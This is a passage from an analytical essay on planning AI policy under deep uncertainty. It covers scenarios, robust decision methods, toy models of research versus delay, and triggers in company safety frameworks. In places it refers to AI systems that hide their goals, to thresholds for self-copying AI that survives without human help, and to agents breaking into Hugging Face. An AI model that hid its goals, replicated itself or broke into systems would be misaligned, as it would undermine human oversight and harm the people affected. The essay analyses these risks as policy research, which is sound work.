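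To avoid choosing between the two arguments, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve a plan, as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also separate policies that help on any timeline from policies that depend on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if advanced AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers, which makes sense if it is not. Governments should say openly which timeline a policy in the second group assumes, and revisit the policy as evidence comes in.

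The distinction is useful, but governments still have to choose which timeline to plan for. For security, Sarma and colleagues tell them to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building a testing facility too soon. This applies the first argument to a single field. It is convincing there because testing facilities are fairly cheap and do little harm if the danger arrives later than assumed, but it would be much less convincing for a ban on large training runs.

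Even policies that respond to events may need an early start. Sarma and colleagues would let governments wait for job losses before expanding support for workers, which puts that response in the second group. But the laws, budgets and training places it needs take years to arrange, so preparing them belongs in the first. Sarma and colleagues also consider AI that arrives early, late or by an unfamiliar technical route, but they largely assume that progress continues and don't develop a scenario of lasting stagnation. Their "any timeline" therefore covers a narrower range than the British or CFG scenarios.

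### "No-regrets" measures and AGI Rideout

American policy discussions often call the first group "no-regrets" actions. About 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol in September 2025 to look for some. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) defines them as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions about AI. Its list resembles Sarma and colleagues' list: independent testing, war games and contingency plans, channels for companies to share information with the government, a central office for AI risk, and coordination with allies.

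"No-regret" is too strong a name for these measures, because hardly any action has zero regret in every future. If AI progress stalls in 2028, a government will wish it had spent some of its testing budget on something else. Like the town's oversized foundations, these measures have a modest cost that may turn out to be unnecessary. "Low-regret" would be more accurate, and it would prompt people to ask how low the regret is.

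Many participants at the Capitol also thought that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. This is true of small or reversible steps. For large steps that are hard to undo, such as the premature regulation that worries Sarma and colleagues, uncertainty can equally be a reason to wait.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, seek robustness in a different way in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They start from the danger that countries will race towards AGI because each expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that an attack would be less tempting. The United States would try neither to win the race nor to slow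 it, whereas Plan A depends on controlling the pace. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

Rideout is more substantial than a list of offices and forums, because it would protect the country directly if something went wrong. It also suits a wide range of dates, but a strategy that is robust to one uncertainty can be fragile to another. Frelinger and Mueller are mainly concerned with conflict between states, whereas much of the danger in the British Take-Off scenario comes from AI systems that hide their goals and already have significant control over critical systems. Defences against a foreign rival might help to contain such systems, but planners would have to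 check this separately. If the defences relied on similar AI, they could make matters worse.

### Futures outside the set

Six scales with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, and the British set contains five. Most of the others probably add little, and many are incoherent. The set was meant to present a few worlds different enough to challenge officials' assumptions, not to be a representative sample. Five stories that people remember may also influence a decision more than a table of every combination.

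Researchers who reduce the number of Colorado River flow scenarios can run simulations to check whether the smaller set still identifies the same robust policies. Scenario writers have no such check, so they may leave out a future that would have changed the ranking of policies.

Take-Off, the only British scenario in which AI beats experts at virtually everything, also has weak security, little cooperation and an arms race. If a policy fails there and succeeds in the other four, officials cannot tell whether fast progress, rivalry or poor security caused the failure. Scenario discovery is designed to identify the cause, but it needs many futures in which these conditions vary separately. A sixth scenario with equally fast progress and close cooperation would help a little. CFG's Diplomacy scenarios may also help, and a department could reasonably test important policies against both the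 British and CFG scenarios.

A set of scenarios can also leave out plausible dates. In Take-Off, the fastest scenario in the official British set, AI surpasses the experts from 2029. Lifland and colleagues think this is roughly as likely as not to happen before 2028, unless someone deliberately slows development. A programme that takes two years to deliver could pass the test with a 2029 date but fail it with a 2027 one.

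CFG finished its scenarios in 2025, and its slow-progress scenario, Plateau, is already out of date. In Plateau, the largest models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026, investment dries up, and progress has flattened by the end of the year. METR found instead that progress at Anthropic had sped up. A plateau may still come later, and the British team, writing a year after CFG, has its slowdown begin after 2028. But a plateau that starts from far more capable AI would give criminals more powerful tools and put more jobs at stake, so policies that worked in the original scenario need to be tested again.

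Short scenarios are at least easy to replace. The Government Office for Science rewrote all of its narratives for 2026 and added a scenario called Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. It also lists assumptions that users may want to change. For instance, the scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though law, cost or public distrust could prevent that. Officials will get more from the five scenarios if they write their own variations than if they only check a policy against each one as a formality.

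### Too weak for the fast future

A measure that everyone can accept in every scenario may be too weak for the scenario that matters most. In July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington to look for economic policies that would work in both a "Slow" future and a "Fast" one, in which jobs disappear before new ones replace them. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* records support for taxes on wealth generated by AI, wider collective bargaining, better unemployment insurance and far more training. Yet many participants worried that these measures might be too weak for the disruption of the fast future. They also disagreed about whether training would work in both futures. People in the American discussions generally favoured it in both, while those in the global discussions more often thought it suited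 the slow future and preferred public investment and social protection for the fast one.

The unease came from one workshop and doesn't prove that the policies would fail. But the method tends to produce weak lists. Requiring a policy to do well in all five scenarios rules out drastic measures, which usually do harm in at least one. Plan A's inspection of data centres would be a heavy burden in a world where AI had stalled, so it would probably be rejected early. CFG acknowledges that its list may omit important policies because they suit only particular scenarios.

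Sarma and colleagues report that, in their experience, plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that also work in easier ones. *AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis' research agenda, treats the arrival of transformative AI within a decade as one of the most treacherous cases, because society would have so little time to adapt. Planners could therefore design for the worst future first and then check what drawbacks the design would have in the others. This works well for skilled staff and testing facilities, but less well for emergency powers or strict limits on computing, which a government would regret imposing if progress stalled. Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of their own preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

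A better answer is to keep one list of measures that suit every scenario, which governments can start at once, and another of stronger measures for particular scenarios, which they design in advance and hold back. The British scenarios suit this approach because the Government Office for Science recommends them for contingency planning as well as for testing policies. Acting on the first list can also make the second more usable, because a government that has already hired experts and built testing facilities is better able to carry out an emergency plan.

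Someone still has to decide how to divide the money between the two lists. Suppose that one measure would improve the outcome by 10 points in every scenario, while another would improve it by 60 in a takeoff and make it 5 points worse in each of the others. Only the first passes the test of robustness. But if p is the probability of a takeoff, the second has an expected value of 65p − 5, which exceeds the first measure's 10 points when p is above about 23%. Convergence Analysis accepts that planners will face such choices, because most strategies work in some scenarios and not in others, and it recommends scenario planning partly to discover which questions need a forecast. The British and CFG teams both declined to estimate how likely their scenarios are, so a minister choosing between these two measures will have to get the probability from somewhere else.

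## Whether these methods can work without an accepted model of AI progress

Scenario writers can judge a policy without a computer, but RDM analysts need a model that turns an action and a set of assumptions into a result. Staged planners need at least a rough model to estimate when a policy will stop working. The Bureau of Reclamation had a detailed simulation of the Colorado River before its study began. Nobody has a similar model for AI safety that both sides of a dispute would accept, so these methods may be of little use there.

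### Disputed inputs and disputed relations

A reservoir model rests on simple accounting:

storage next month = storage this month + inflow − releases − evaporation

Engineers have decades of gauge readings, so they can test such a model by feeding in past inflows and comparing the results with measured lake levels. The Colorado River states disagree about how much water the river will carry in 2050 and how many people will want it. If they agreed on those figures, they would largely agree on the level of Lake Mead. In XLRM terms, they dispute the outside uncertainties (X) but not the relations between causes and results (R).

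With AI, people could agree on every input and still disagree about the result. Suppose everyone accepted that transformative AI will arrive in 2032, that three companies will lead, and that governments will triple their spending on alignment research next year. They would still have no agreed way to work out how the extra money would change the risk of catastrophe. It might halve the risk, do nothing because the researchers were studying the wrong problem, or raise the risk by helping companies build stronger systems sooner. With a river model, people can at least agree on the direction of an effect, since a city that uses less water leaves more in the lake.

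There is no accepted model of AI progress or of how safety measures affect outcomes, and the second is further off. People have built several models of AI progress that can be tested a little against events. By July 2026, for example, further data had led Lifland and Kokotajlo to raise their estimate of progress from 65% to about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues still consider the field immature compared with weather forecasting or macroeconomics, where rival groups have refined their models for decades. They compare it to the early days of climate projection. A model of how safety measures affect outcomes would be much harder to test, because nobody has yet succeeded or failed at aligning a superintelligence.

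According to this objection, planners can use DMDU methods without agreeing on probabilities only because they can rely on R, the model that links policies to outcomes. Without R, analysts have no table of successes and failures to search and no way to estimate when a policy reaches its tipping point.

### What an untested model can do

Defenders of DMDU can reply that RAND's definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about the model, so the methods should work despite it. As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains, RDM analysts already test plans under many different sets of assumptions, and they can also vary the relations within a model. Rennels and colleagues tested climate policies in 100 models because economists disagreed about how warming harms growth. On this view, the models only have to be plausible and different from one another.

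The reply is convincing when the aim is to find faults. One plausible run in which a plan fails is enough to show that it can fail, and planners then have to change the plan or explain why the run could not happen, even if they don't believe the model is accurate. Showing that a plan is safe is much harder, because the runs would have to include every serious way for it to go wrong, and an untested model cannot guarantee that they do.

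Someone also has to decide what counts as plausible. Robalino and Lempert discarded any combination of inputs that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use. An analyst of AI alignment has no comparable record to test inputs against. If she includes every relationship that some expert believes in, each strategy will backfire under at least one of them and so have high regret there. If she leaves out the relationships she finds far-fetched, her own judgement may determine the answer.

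Many models can also all leave out the same important factor, because modellers read one another's work. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms. When Lifland and colleagues added this step, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model.

### The models available in late 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is probably the most detailed public attempt to calculate how AI might speed up its own development. The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over a company's coding. In the second, its skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, which the modellers call research taste, rises to match the best human researcher's. In the third, it improves itself without human help.

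The speed of the third stage depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how quickly the AI's research taste improves. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of automated coding. He raised this to 30% on his own judgement, largely because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

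Only some of the model's values come from data, and its builders call the rest intuitive guesses. When they replaced their earlier model, the predicted date for full coding automation moved about three to five years later, mostly because they had changed how they modeled research automation. These changes affected their views more than all the new evidence did. At least in this case, the dispute over the model's structure (R) mattered more than the dispute over its uncertain inputs (X).

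Two other models start from the computing power needed to train AGI. Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, followed it with GATE in 2025. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more computing power AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes on more tasks, research goes faster and developers get more out of each chip. GATE combines this forecast with a model of how automation affects the whole economy. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034. Davidson's original settings gave 2040, but newer data on computing power and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

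Models of AI races are mostly about incentives. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces the subject through the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each be careful or hurry. Each gets 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 1 point instead of 3. Game theorists can add more companies or repeated rounds, but somebody still has to supply the payoffs, including how much safer a careful company is.

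People can also play out an AI race in a role-playing game. In *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and AI companies, and dice settle some events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 of these games. The facilitators came to take luck seriously and to prefer governance proposals that could work across many different turns of events. Players can try moves that no programmer would have thought of, but 43 games are far too few for a statistical search.

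| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | computing power, labour, coding ability, research taste | dates for automated coding, automated research and superintelligence | automated chip production, separate limits on data, success of safety work |
| Davidson's model and GATE | computing power needed for AGI, share of research tasks that AI can do | date of AGI and speed of takeoff; in GATE, also economic effects | success of safety work |
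| Prisoner's dilemma | payoffs for being careful or hurrying | whether rivals hurry | timing, and whether care makes a system safe |
| *Intelligence Rising* | players' choices and dice | the course of each game | enough repeated games to separate causes |

An RDM analyst would mind the spread of dates less than a forecaster would, because she wants a range. The missing safety outcomes are a bigger problem, though the August revision of the AI Futures Model has narrowed that gap somewhat. It simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, so Lifland and colleagues can now estimate how a limit on computing power would change their dates. An RDM study could treat such limits as the levers and the resulting delay as the measure of success, and test each limit under thousands of assumptions. People arguing about Plan A could use the result, but they would still have to argue about what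 alignment researchers could do with the time.

Applying RDM to existing models of AI progress would require little new programming. The AI Futures Project already runs its model many times with different inputs, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone enter their own values into Davidson's model. The modellers use the runs to produce a forecast, whereas an RDM analyst would use them to find the conditions under which a plan fails.

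Some of them vary the structure by hand. Brendan Halstead, who works on the AI Futures Model, knew it left out faster chip production, so he capped the length of takeoff at ten, five or two years in three-quarters of his runs. To allow for delays nobody had thought of, he also imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of them. He was adjusting a forecast, but someone testing a plan could use the same technique.

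### Two forum proposals

*Rebooting AI Governance*, a forum post from 2023, proposed building the missing model from the bottom up. Its author favours an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate actors follow their own rules and the overall result emerges from their interactions. In a model of existential risk, the agents would include developers, regulators, international bodies, the public and the AI systems themselves. The post uses XLRM to list what the model would need:

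- the uncertainties include how quickly capabilities grow, how many secret AGI projects exist, and how willing the public is to push back;
- the levers include licences, audits, spending on safety research, and chips that save occasional snapshots of the model they are training;
- the relations include how developers respond to regulation;
- the measures of success include public trust, the cost of compliance, and how well AI behaviour matches human values.

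Analysts would search for futures in which things go badly, use an evolutionary algorithm to find combinations of policies that do well in them, and then test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. This is a sensible variation on many-objective RDM because the search no longer depends on a single best-estimate future.

The third item is the difficult one. To calculate how well AI behaviour matches human values, the program would need a rule for how licences or safety spending change that match, and experts disagree about that rule. When a reader asked what the approach looked like with real inputs and what it implied for priorities, the author replied that nobody had tried it and that the conclusions would have to wait for a model.

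Another reader compared the proposal with MTAIR, a project that maps hypotheses about AI risk and how they depend on one another. Its team hoped to turn the map into a quantitative model, using experts' estimates that users could replace with their own. Such a map could help an RDM analyst because it shows where people disagree about R. But MTAIR's planned outputs were probabilities, such as the chance that a given approach prevents a catastrophe.

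A second forum post, from 2026, called for exploratory modelling of more practical questions. It suggested an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy to adapt it for them. Its main example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC's factories might survive, be captured by an invader or be destroyed by their owners. The United States might or might not have stockpiled chips, and the Dutch government might or might not agree to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. A think tank would want to know in advance which of its proposals suited each combination.

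The post explains RDM through the board game Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves is lost as soon as the opponent does something else. It would be better to test a simple rule, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, in billions of simulated games and see when it fails. The analogy is helpful, but Othello has known rules, so every simulated game could really happen. The post gives the project full marks for tractability because the method is tried and tested. That seems too optimistic, because the method has mostly succeeded where people already had a good model.

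Still, supply chains are a better place to start than alignment. Analysts know roughly how many chips each factory produces, how long a new factory takes to build and which officials control exports. They could check parts of a supply-chain model against past shortages. The author also warned that if one base model succeeded and many think tanks relied on it, they would all make the same mistakes.

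As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a completed application of RDM to AI policy, and the 2026 post's author knew of no one doing such work. Some people who study AI safety policy know the RDM literature. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's RDM tools and a study that used RDM to evaluate British support for nuclear power. Sarma and colleagues work at RAND, where RDM began, yet their report on AGI simulates no strategies. The lack of a finished study is only weak evidence that the task is too hard, because there is little sign that anyone with a budget has tried.

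### A toy model of research and delay

A very small model shows what an analyst can learn without data, and how easily the lesson can change. Suppose that safety work needs n years at its present speed and that transformative AI arrives in T years. With no further action, the work is ready in time if n ≤ T. A government can afford one of two measures:

- faster research, which completes 1.5 years' worth of work each year and so succeeds if n ≤ 1.5T;
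- a capacity to delay AI by 2 years, which succeeds if n ≤ T + 2.

The table gives the largest n, in years, that each option can handle.

| AI arrives in | No further action | Faster research | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 years | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 years | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 years | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 24 years | 24 | 36 | 26 |

The two measures are equally good when 1.5T = T + 2, which gives T = 4. If AI arrives sooner, delay succeeds in every case where faster research would, and in some others too. If AI arrives later, the reverse holds, and both results are true whatever the distribution of n. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore agree that faster research is never the better choice if AI is less than four years away. To choose between the measures, they only need to settle whether T is above or below four. If they cannot, they will need to weigh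 the possible values of T and n.

More generally, if research goes k times as fast and the possible delay is d years, faster research covers more cases when

T > d / (k − 1)

If the extra money made research only 1.2 times as fast, the threshold would rise from four years to ten. A government that could afford both measures would succeed whenever n ≤ 1.5(T + 2), so it would do better with both than with either alone, whatever the date.

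So far the model has left out competitors. Suppose a rival is one year behind and refuses to pause, but will adopt any safety work that is ready. Transformative AI then arrives in T + 1 years at the latest, so pausing can add at most one year, and faster research covers more cases once T exceeds two years. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American ones, though they thought the gap might be larger. With a four-month lead, the threshold falls to eight months.

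A rival that ignores safety work is more dangerous. A leader that waits only as long as it needs to can still succeed if n ≤ T + 1, provided its safe system can then protect people from the rival's. Under this structure, a fixed delay is worse than no action, because a leader that has bound itself to wait the full two years will always come second and fail, even if n < T and it had a safe system ready from the start.

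Safety research might also speed up AI, for example because a system that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to the people building the next one. If AI arrives 1.2 times as fast, researchers have only T/1.2 years, and faster research succeeds if n ≤ 1.25T. Delay then succeeds in more cases than faster research for any T up to eight years. If AI arrives 1.5 times as fast, faster research gains nothing, and with any greater speedup it does harm.

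| Structure | Delay succeeds if | Faster research succeeds if | Research covers more cases when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n ≤ T + 2 | n ≤ 1.5T | T > 4 |
| Rival one year behind adopts safety work | n ≤ T + 1 | n ≤ 1.5T | T > 2 |
| Research makes AI arrive 1.2 times as fast | n ≤ T + 2 | n ≤ 1.25T | T > 8 |
| Both changes | n ≤ T + 1 | n ≤ 1.25T | T > 4 |

With both changes the threshold returns to four years, but each measure can then handle only five years of work, compared with six in the original. The final column alone could therefore mislead a reader.

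Suppose the model is changed again so that the last year of safety work has to use the finished system, as some of the tests in Karnofsky's nearcast would. Faster research cuts that work to eight months, but without a delay there is no time to do it, so faster research fails for every n and T. A two-year delay works as well as it did in the original model.

Sampling a million pairs of n and T in the original model would have produced the four-year threshold every time. Changing the model's structure moved the threshold to two years and to eight, and made one measure or the other useless. When the relations are in dispute, building ten crude models with different structures is probably more useful than running one model ten thousand times.

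The exercise also identifies questions that people can investigate: how far behind the rivals are, whether past safety research made models more capable, and how much of the remaining work needs access to the most advanced systems. Answering these questions doesn't require an accepted model of AI progress, and the answers would help people choose between research and delay even if the experts never agreed on n.

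### Searching for the futures that break a plan

An untested model is better at finding ways a plan could fail than at ranking plans, so the most promising approach for now may be to start from an existing plan written for a single assumed future. Such a plan already specifies who acts and when, which is hard to work out. An analyst can treat it as the candidate strategy, list the conditions it relies on, and search for combinations of conditions that make it fail.

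Plan A is a good candidate because its authors gave figures, such as the somewhat more than ten years that a cheating government might need to build a dangerous system with a hidden 1.5% of chips. Assume that the time is 12 years and that it is inversely proportional to the share of chips hidden. If h is that share, in per cent, the time in years is

12 × 1.5 / h = 18 / h

The treaty has to hold for 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, so the plan fails if inspectors miss more than about 1.6% of the chips. If they found 97% of the chips instead of 98.5%, the cheater could have a dangerous system in only six years, by 2035.

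Such a thin margin would be alarming if the formula were right, but the formula is almost certainly too simple. Spies might find the hidden chips after a few years. A secret project might lack good researchers, or the two governments might finish their alignment work early and stop depending on the treaty. Each of these good objections adds a relation to the model. The analyst can include them all, vary how well the spies and the secret researchers perform, and use scenario discovery to find which combinations still make the plan fail. Supporters and critics would then argue about detection rates, which is more productive than arguing about whether the whole story is realistic.

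The search can also help the AI Futures Project choose which scenarios to write next, since the group cannot write a full one for every variation. If the plan usually failed in a crude model when inspectors missed 3% of the chips and alignment took more than eight years, the group could write a short scenario set in that world and work out what each government would do. The writers might then notice something the analyst had left out of the model.

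A determined opponent can break any plan in this way, so the analyst should also run the alternatives in the futures where the plan fails. If domestic regulation and an unrestricted race also fail in a future where Plan A fails, Plan A's regret there is zero, and its failure is no reason to prefer either alternative. People should trust these comparisons less than the list of weaknesses, because the model has to represent each option fairly for the comparisons to hold.

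### Cheaper models from language models

Language models can already do part of this work. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant plain descriptions of two planning problems and asked it to build models for DMDU software. In one problem, a town's industry and farms pollute a lake that may suddenly become choked with algae. In the other, a wind-power company bids in an electricity market without knowing how much the wind will blow. In four steps, ChatGPT identified the parts of the problem, added the points of view of different parties, combined them into one model and wrote the program. The researchers checked each step and asked for corrections.

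ChatGPT produced usable models after a few corrections. The first step needed less than one correction on average when ChatGPT was given a full description of the electricity market, and between four and five when the description was brief. ChatGPT also contributed ideas. Given only the name of an environmental regulator, it proposed that the regulator might control an emissions cap, the removal of pollution, and a tax.

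Some of its mistakes would matter a great deal in an RDM study because they can hide the futures in which a plan fails. It first treated the level of pollution at which the lake tips over as a constant, and its program later looked for a deeply uncertain value among the fixed ones. It also got the distribution of natural pollution wrong, and in the electricity market it mishandled bids at the final price.

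The researchers caught these errors partly because they knew the right answers. The lake problem is a standard test case with a public program to compare against, and the researchers had their own baseline for the electricity market. A team modelling an AI treaty would have nothing to compare with. Newer language models probably make fewer programming mistakes, but a correctly written program can still contain a false assumption about how governments behave.

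Language models could also simulate the governments. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a system in which policy experts can together explore a running simulation whose agents are language models. With such agents, modellers might not have to write a rule for every regulator and company in an agent-based model. But the agents' behaviour would then depend on what the language model had learned about regulators, which is also hard to test. Experts may not use the system either, since earlier tools for deep uncertainty often weren't widely adopted because they did not match how experts reason.

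If programming becomes cheap, most of a study's cost will come from meetings where people decide which relations are plausible. The savings would be well spent on building more models from rival points of view. Supporters of a treaty, its opponents and people who expect AI to stall could each describe how they think the world works, have a language model turn the description into a program, and check the program themselves. An analyst could then test the same plan in all of the programs. A single language model might fill the gaps in every description with the same assumptions, so it would be better for the groups to use different language models and compare the assumptions each one added.

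## Whether warning signs can come early enough when AI changes within months

A staged plan works only if someone sees the danger in time to act. Planners on the Thames may need thirty years to build a new barrier, but the sea they monitor rises only a few millimetres a year. Most responses to dangerous AI would take less time, but AI also changes much faster than the sea. A company can stop a training run within hours, while a legislature may need years to pass a law, so a warning that gives the company enough time can come too late for the legislature.

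### Safety frameworks as partial staged plans

AI companies already use a kind of trigger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model passes a set level. In staged planning terms, the tests are signposts, the levels are triggers and the safeguards are the prepared actions.

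The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) kept it as the foundation in May when explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No replacement seems to have appeared.

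OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High, which is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which is enough to open new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes the safeguards each level requires.

| | What the company watches | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | help with chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes roles; automated research | safeguards, and a public report on whether the benefits justify the risks | the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and an oversight trust if the case relies heavily on the risks that rivals' AI already poses |
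| Google | help with weapons and cyberattacks; manipulation; stealth; automated research | a response plan, usually with stronger security and a review before release | an internal governance body |
| OpenAI | biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement abilities | at High, security controls and, for the first two, safeguards against misuse; at Critical, unspecified in 2025 | OpenAI, from its own tests and expert assessments |

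Google comes closest to following the timing rule for staged plans, which sets the warning level at the tipping level minus the change expected during the lead time. It sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, so that a model should be flagged before it can reach the critical level between assessments. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the alert threshold. But this margin covers the time between tests, not the time needed to build safeguards, and Google may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches the critical level.

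Some triggers are also defined in a way that makes them come late. One of Google's critical levels applies when AI "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has already sped up substantially. By then, safeguards have to catch up with faster development. The frameworks also mostly bind the company that wrote them and don't set out actions for governments or cloud providers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found rules on accountability in twelve companies' policies but conditions for halting development in only eight.

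Even with a numerical trigger, it can be hard to tell whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes a doubling, so if METR used the same baseline as Anthropic, which it may not have, the best available measurement cannot show whether the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

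### From 27 hours to a working month

On 20 November METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They succeed about half the time at that length, which is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, the number of months until models reach a task length of L hours is

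3.6 × log₂(L / 27)

For two working weeks (80 hours), this gives 5.6 months, or May 2027. A working month (160 hours) takes one more doubling, which gives about 9 months, or late August. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar trigger: once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, planners should revise any plan that assumes a late arrival.

A planner who wants a safeguard in place by the time models reach 160 hours has to start earlier. Because the length grows by doubling, the latest safe trigger comes from dividing instead of subtracting. With a lead time of T months, it is

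160 / 2^(T / 3.6)

| Lead time of the safeguard | Latest safe trigger | When models reach it on this trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 132 hours | late July 2027 |
| 3 months | 90 hours | late May 2027 |
| 6 months | 50 hours | late February 2027 |
| 1 year | 16 hours | late August 2026 |
| 2 years | 1.6 hours | late August 2025 |

The trigger has already passed for any response that takes a year or more. A government that waited until the fortnight mark in May 2027 would have less than four months before the working-month mark.

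Laws usually take longer than that. GovAI traces SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, partly to the companies' frameworks. The governor signed it in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first framework. At METR's rate, task lengths grow about a hundredfold in two years, from 27 hours to more than a working year. Legislators can move faster in an emergency, but they are then likely to have little time to test the rules they write.

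Evaluation also takes time. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had led staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In that time, models at 27 hours would reach between 48 and 86 hours, so they could pass the two-week mark between reports. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Outside evaluation is still at an early stage. On 16 November, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a pilot with four research groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

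Security upgrades may take the longest. Google recommends level 4 on a RAND security scale for protecting the weights (the files that contain a trained model) of AI that can fully automate a research team. It stresses that the whole field would have to adopt this level. Anthropic describes its own work on stopping the best-resourced attackers as "moonshot" research. Nobody can give a reliable lead time for a measure that still needs research, so it is safest to assume that its trigger has already passed.

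### What task length leaves out

These dates depend heavily on the doubling time. Early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues cited a doubling time of about seven months, measured from 2019. At that rate models would reach the fortnight mark in 11 months and the working-month mark in 18. The trigger for a year-long project would be 49 hours, which models would not reach for another six months. A planner using the older figure would therefore think there was time to wait, when under the newer figure the project should have started in August. Accelerating sea-level rise causes the same difficulty for coastal planners, but the rate of AI progress has roughly doubled.

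The measure also covers only part of what people worry about. METR mostly tests software tasks with checkable answers. A model that can complete programming tasks that take a person a month may still be poor at laboratory work, and a model limited to ten-hour tasks may know enough to help someone make a weapon. A 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try again, but too low for a company that wants to hand over its research. The 27-hour figure describes public models, so if a company's unreleased models are three months ahead, every date in the table comes three months sooner inside that company.

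Testing models on longer tasks also takes a lot of human work. Testing them on fifty 160-hour tasks, with one skilled person attempting each task for comparison, would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of one person's time. Many people can share the work, but they need to start well before models can complete tasks that long.

Task length is therefore a reasonable signal for when to review a plan, but on its own it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

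### RAND's warning about trip wires

Sarma and colleagues go further and advise against letting any such indicator trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues argue that people cannot specify the right threshold in advance, disagree about what it means when a model crosses one, and cannot foresee the circumstances that determine the best response. Indicators should instead give officials a shared vocabulary and a reason to review their plans.

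No government had promised to do anything when an AI passed a professional examination, so the lack of a response does not show that promises fail. Anthropic's record is more relevant because the company did attach consequences to its thresholds. In 2023 it set one for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help, and a model that crossed it would have needed stronger safeguards. A year later Anthropic decided that those abilities did not call for the safeguards after all, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. That decision may well have been right, but it supports RAND's point that people set thresholds badly in advance. It also shows that the company that would have paid for the safeguards gets to move the thresholds.

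The time officials spend reviewing a warning sign adds to the lead time for a response. If they need two months to decide what a signal means, and the response takes ten months to prepare, the lead time is a year. Sarma and colleagues concede that if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, officials may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is clear.

### The Scenario Response Registry

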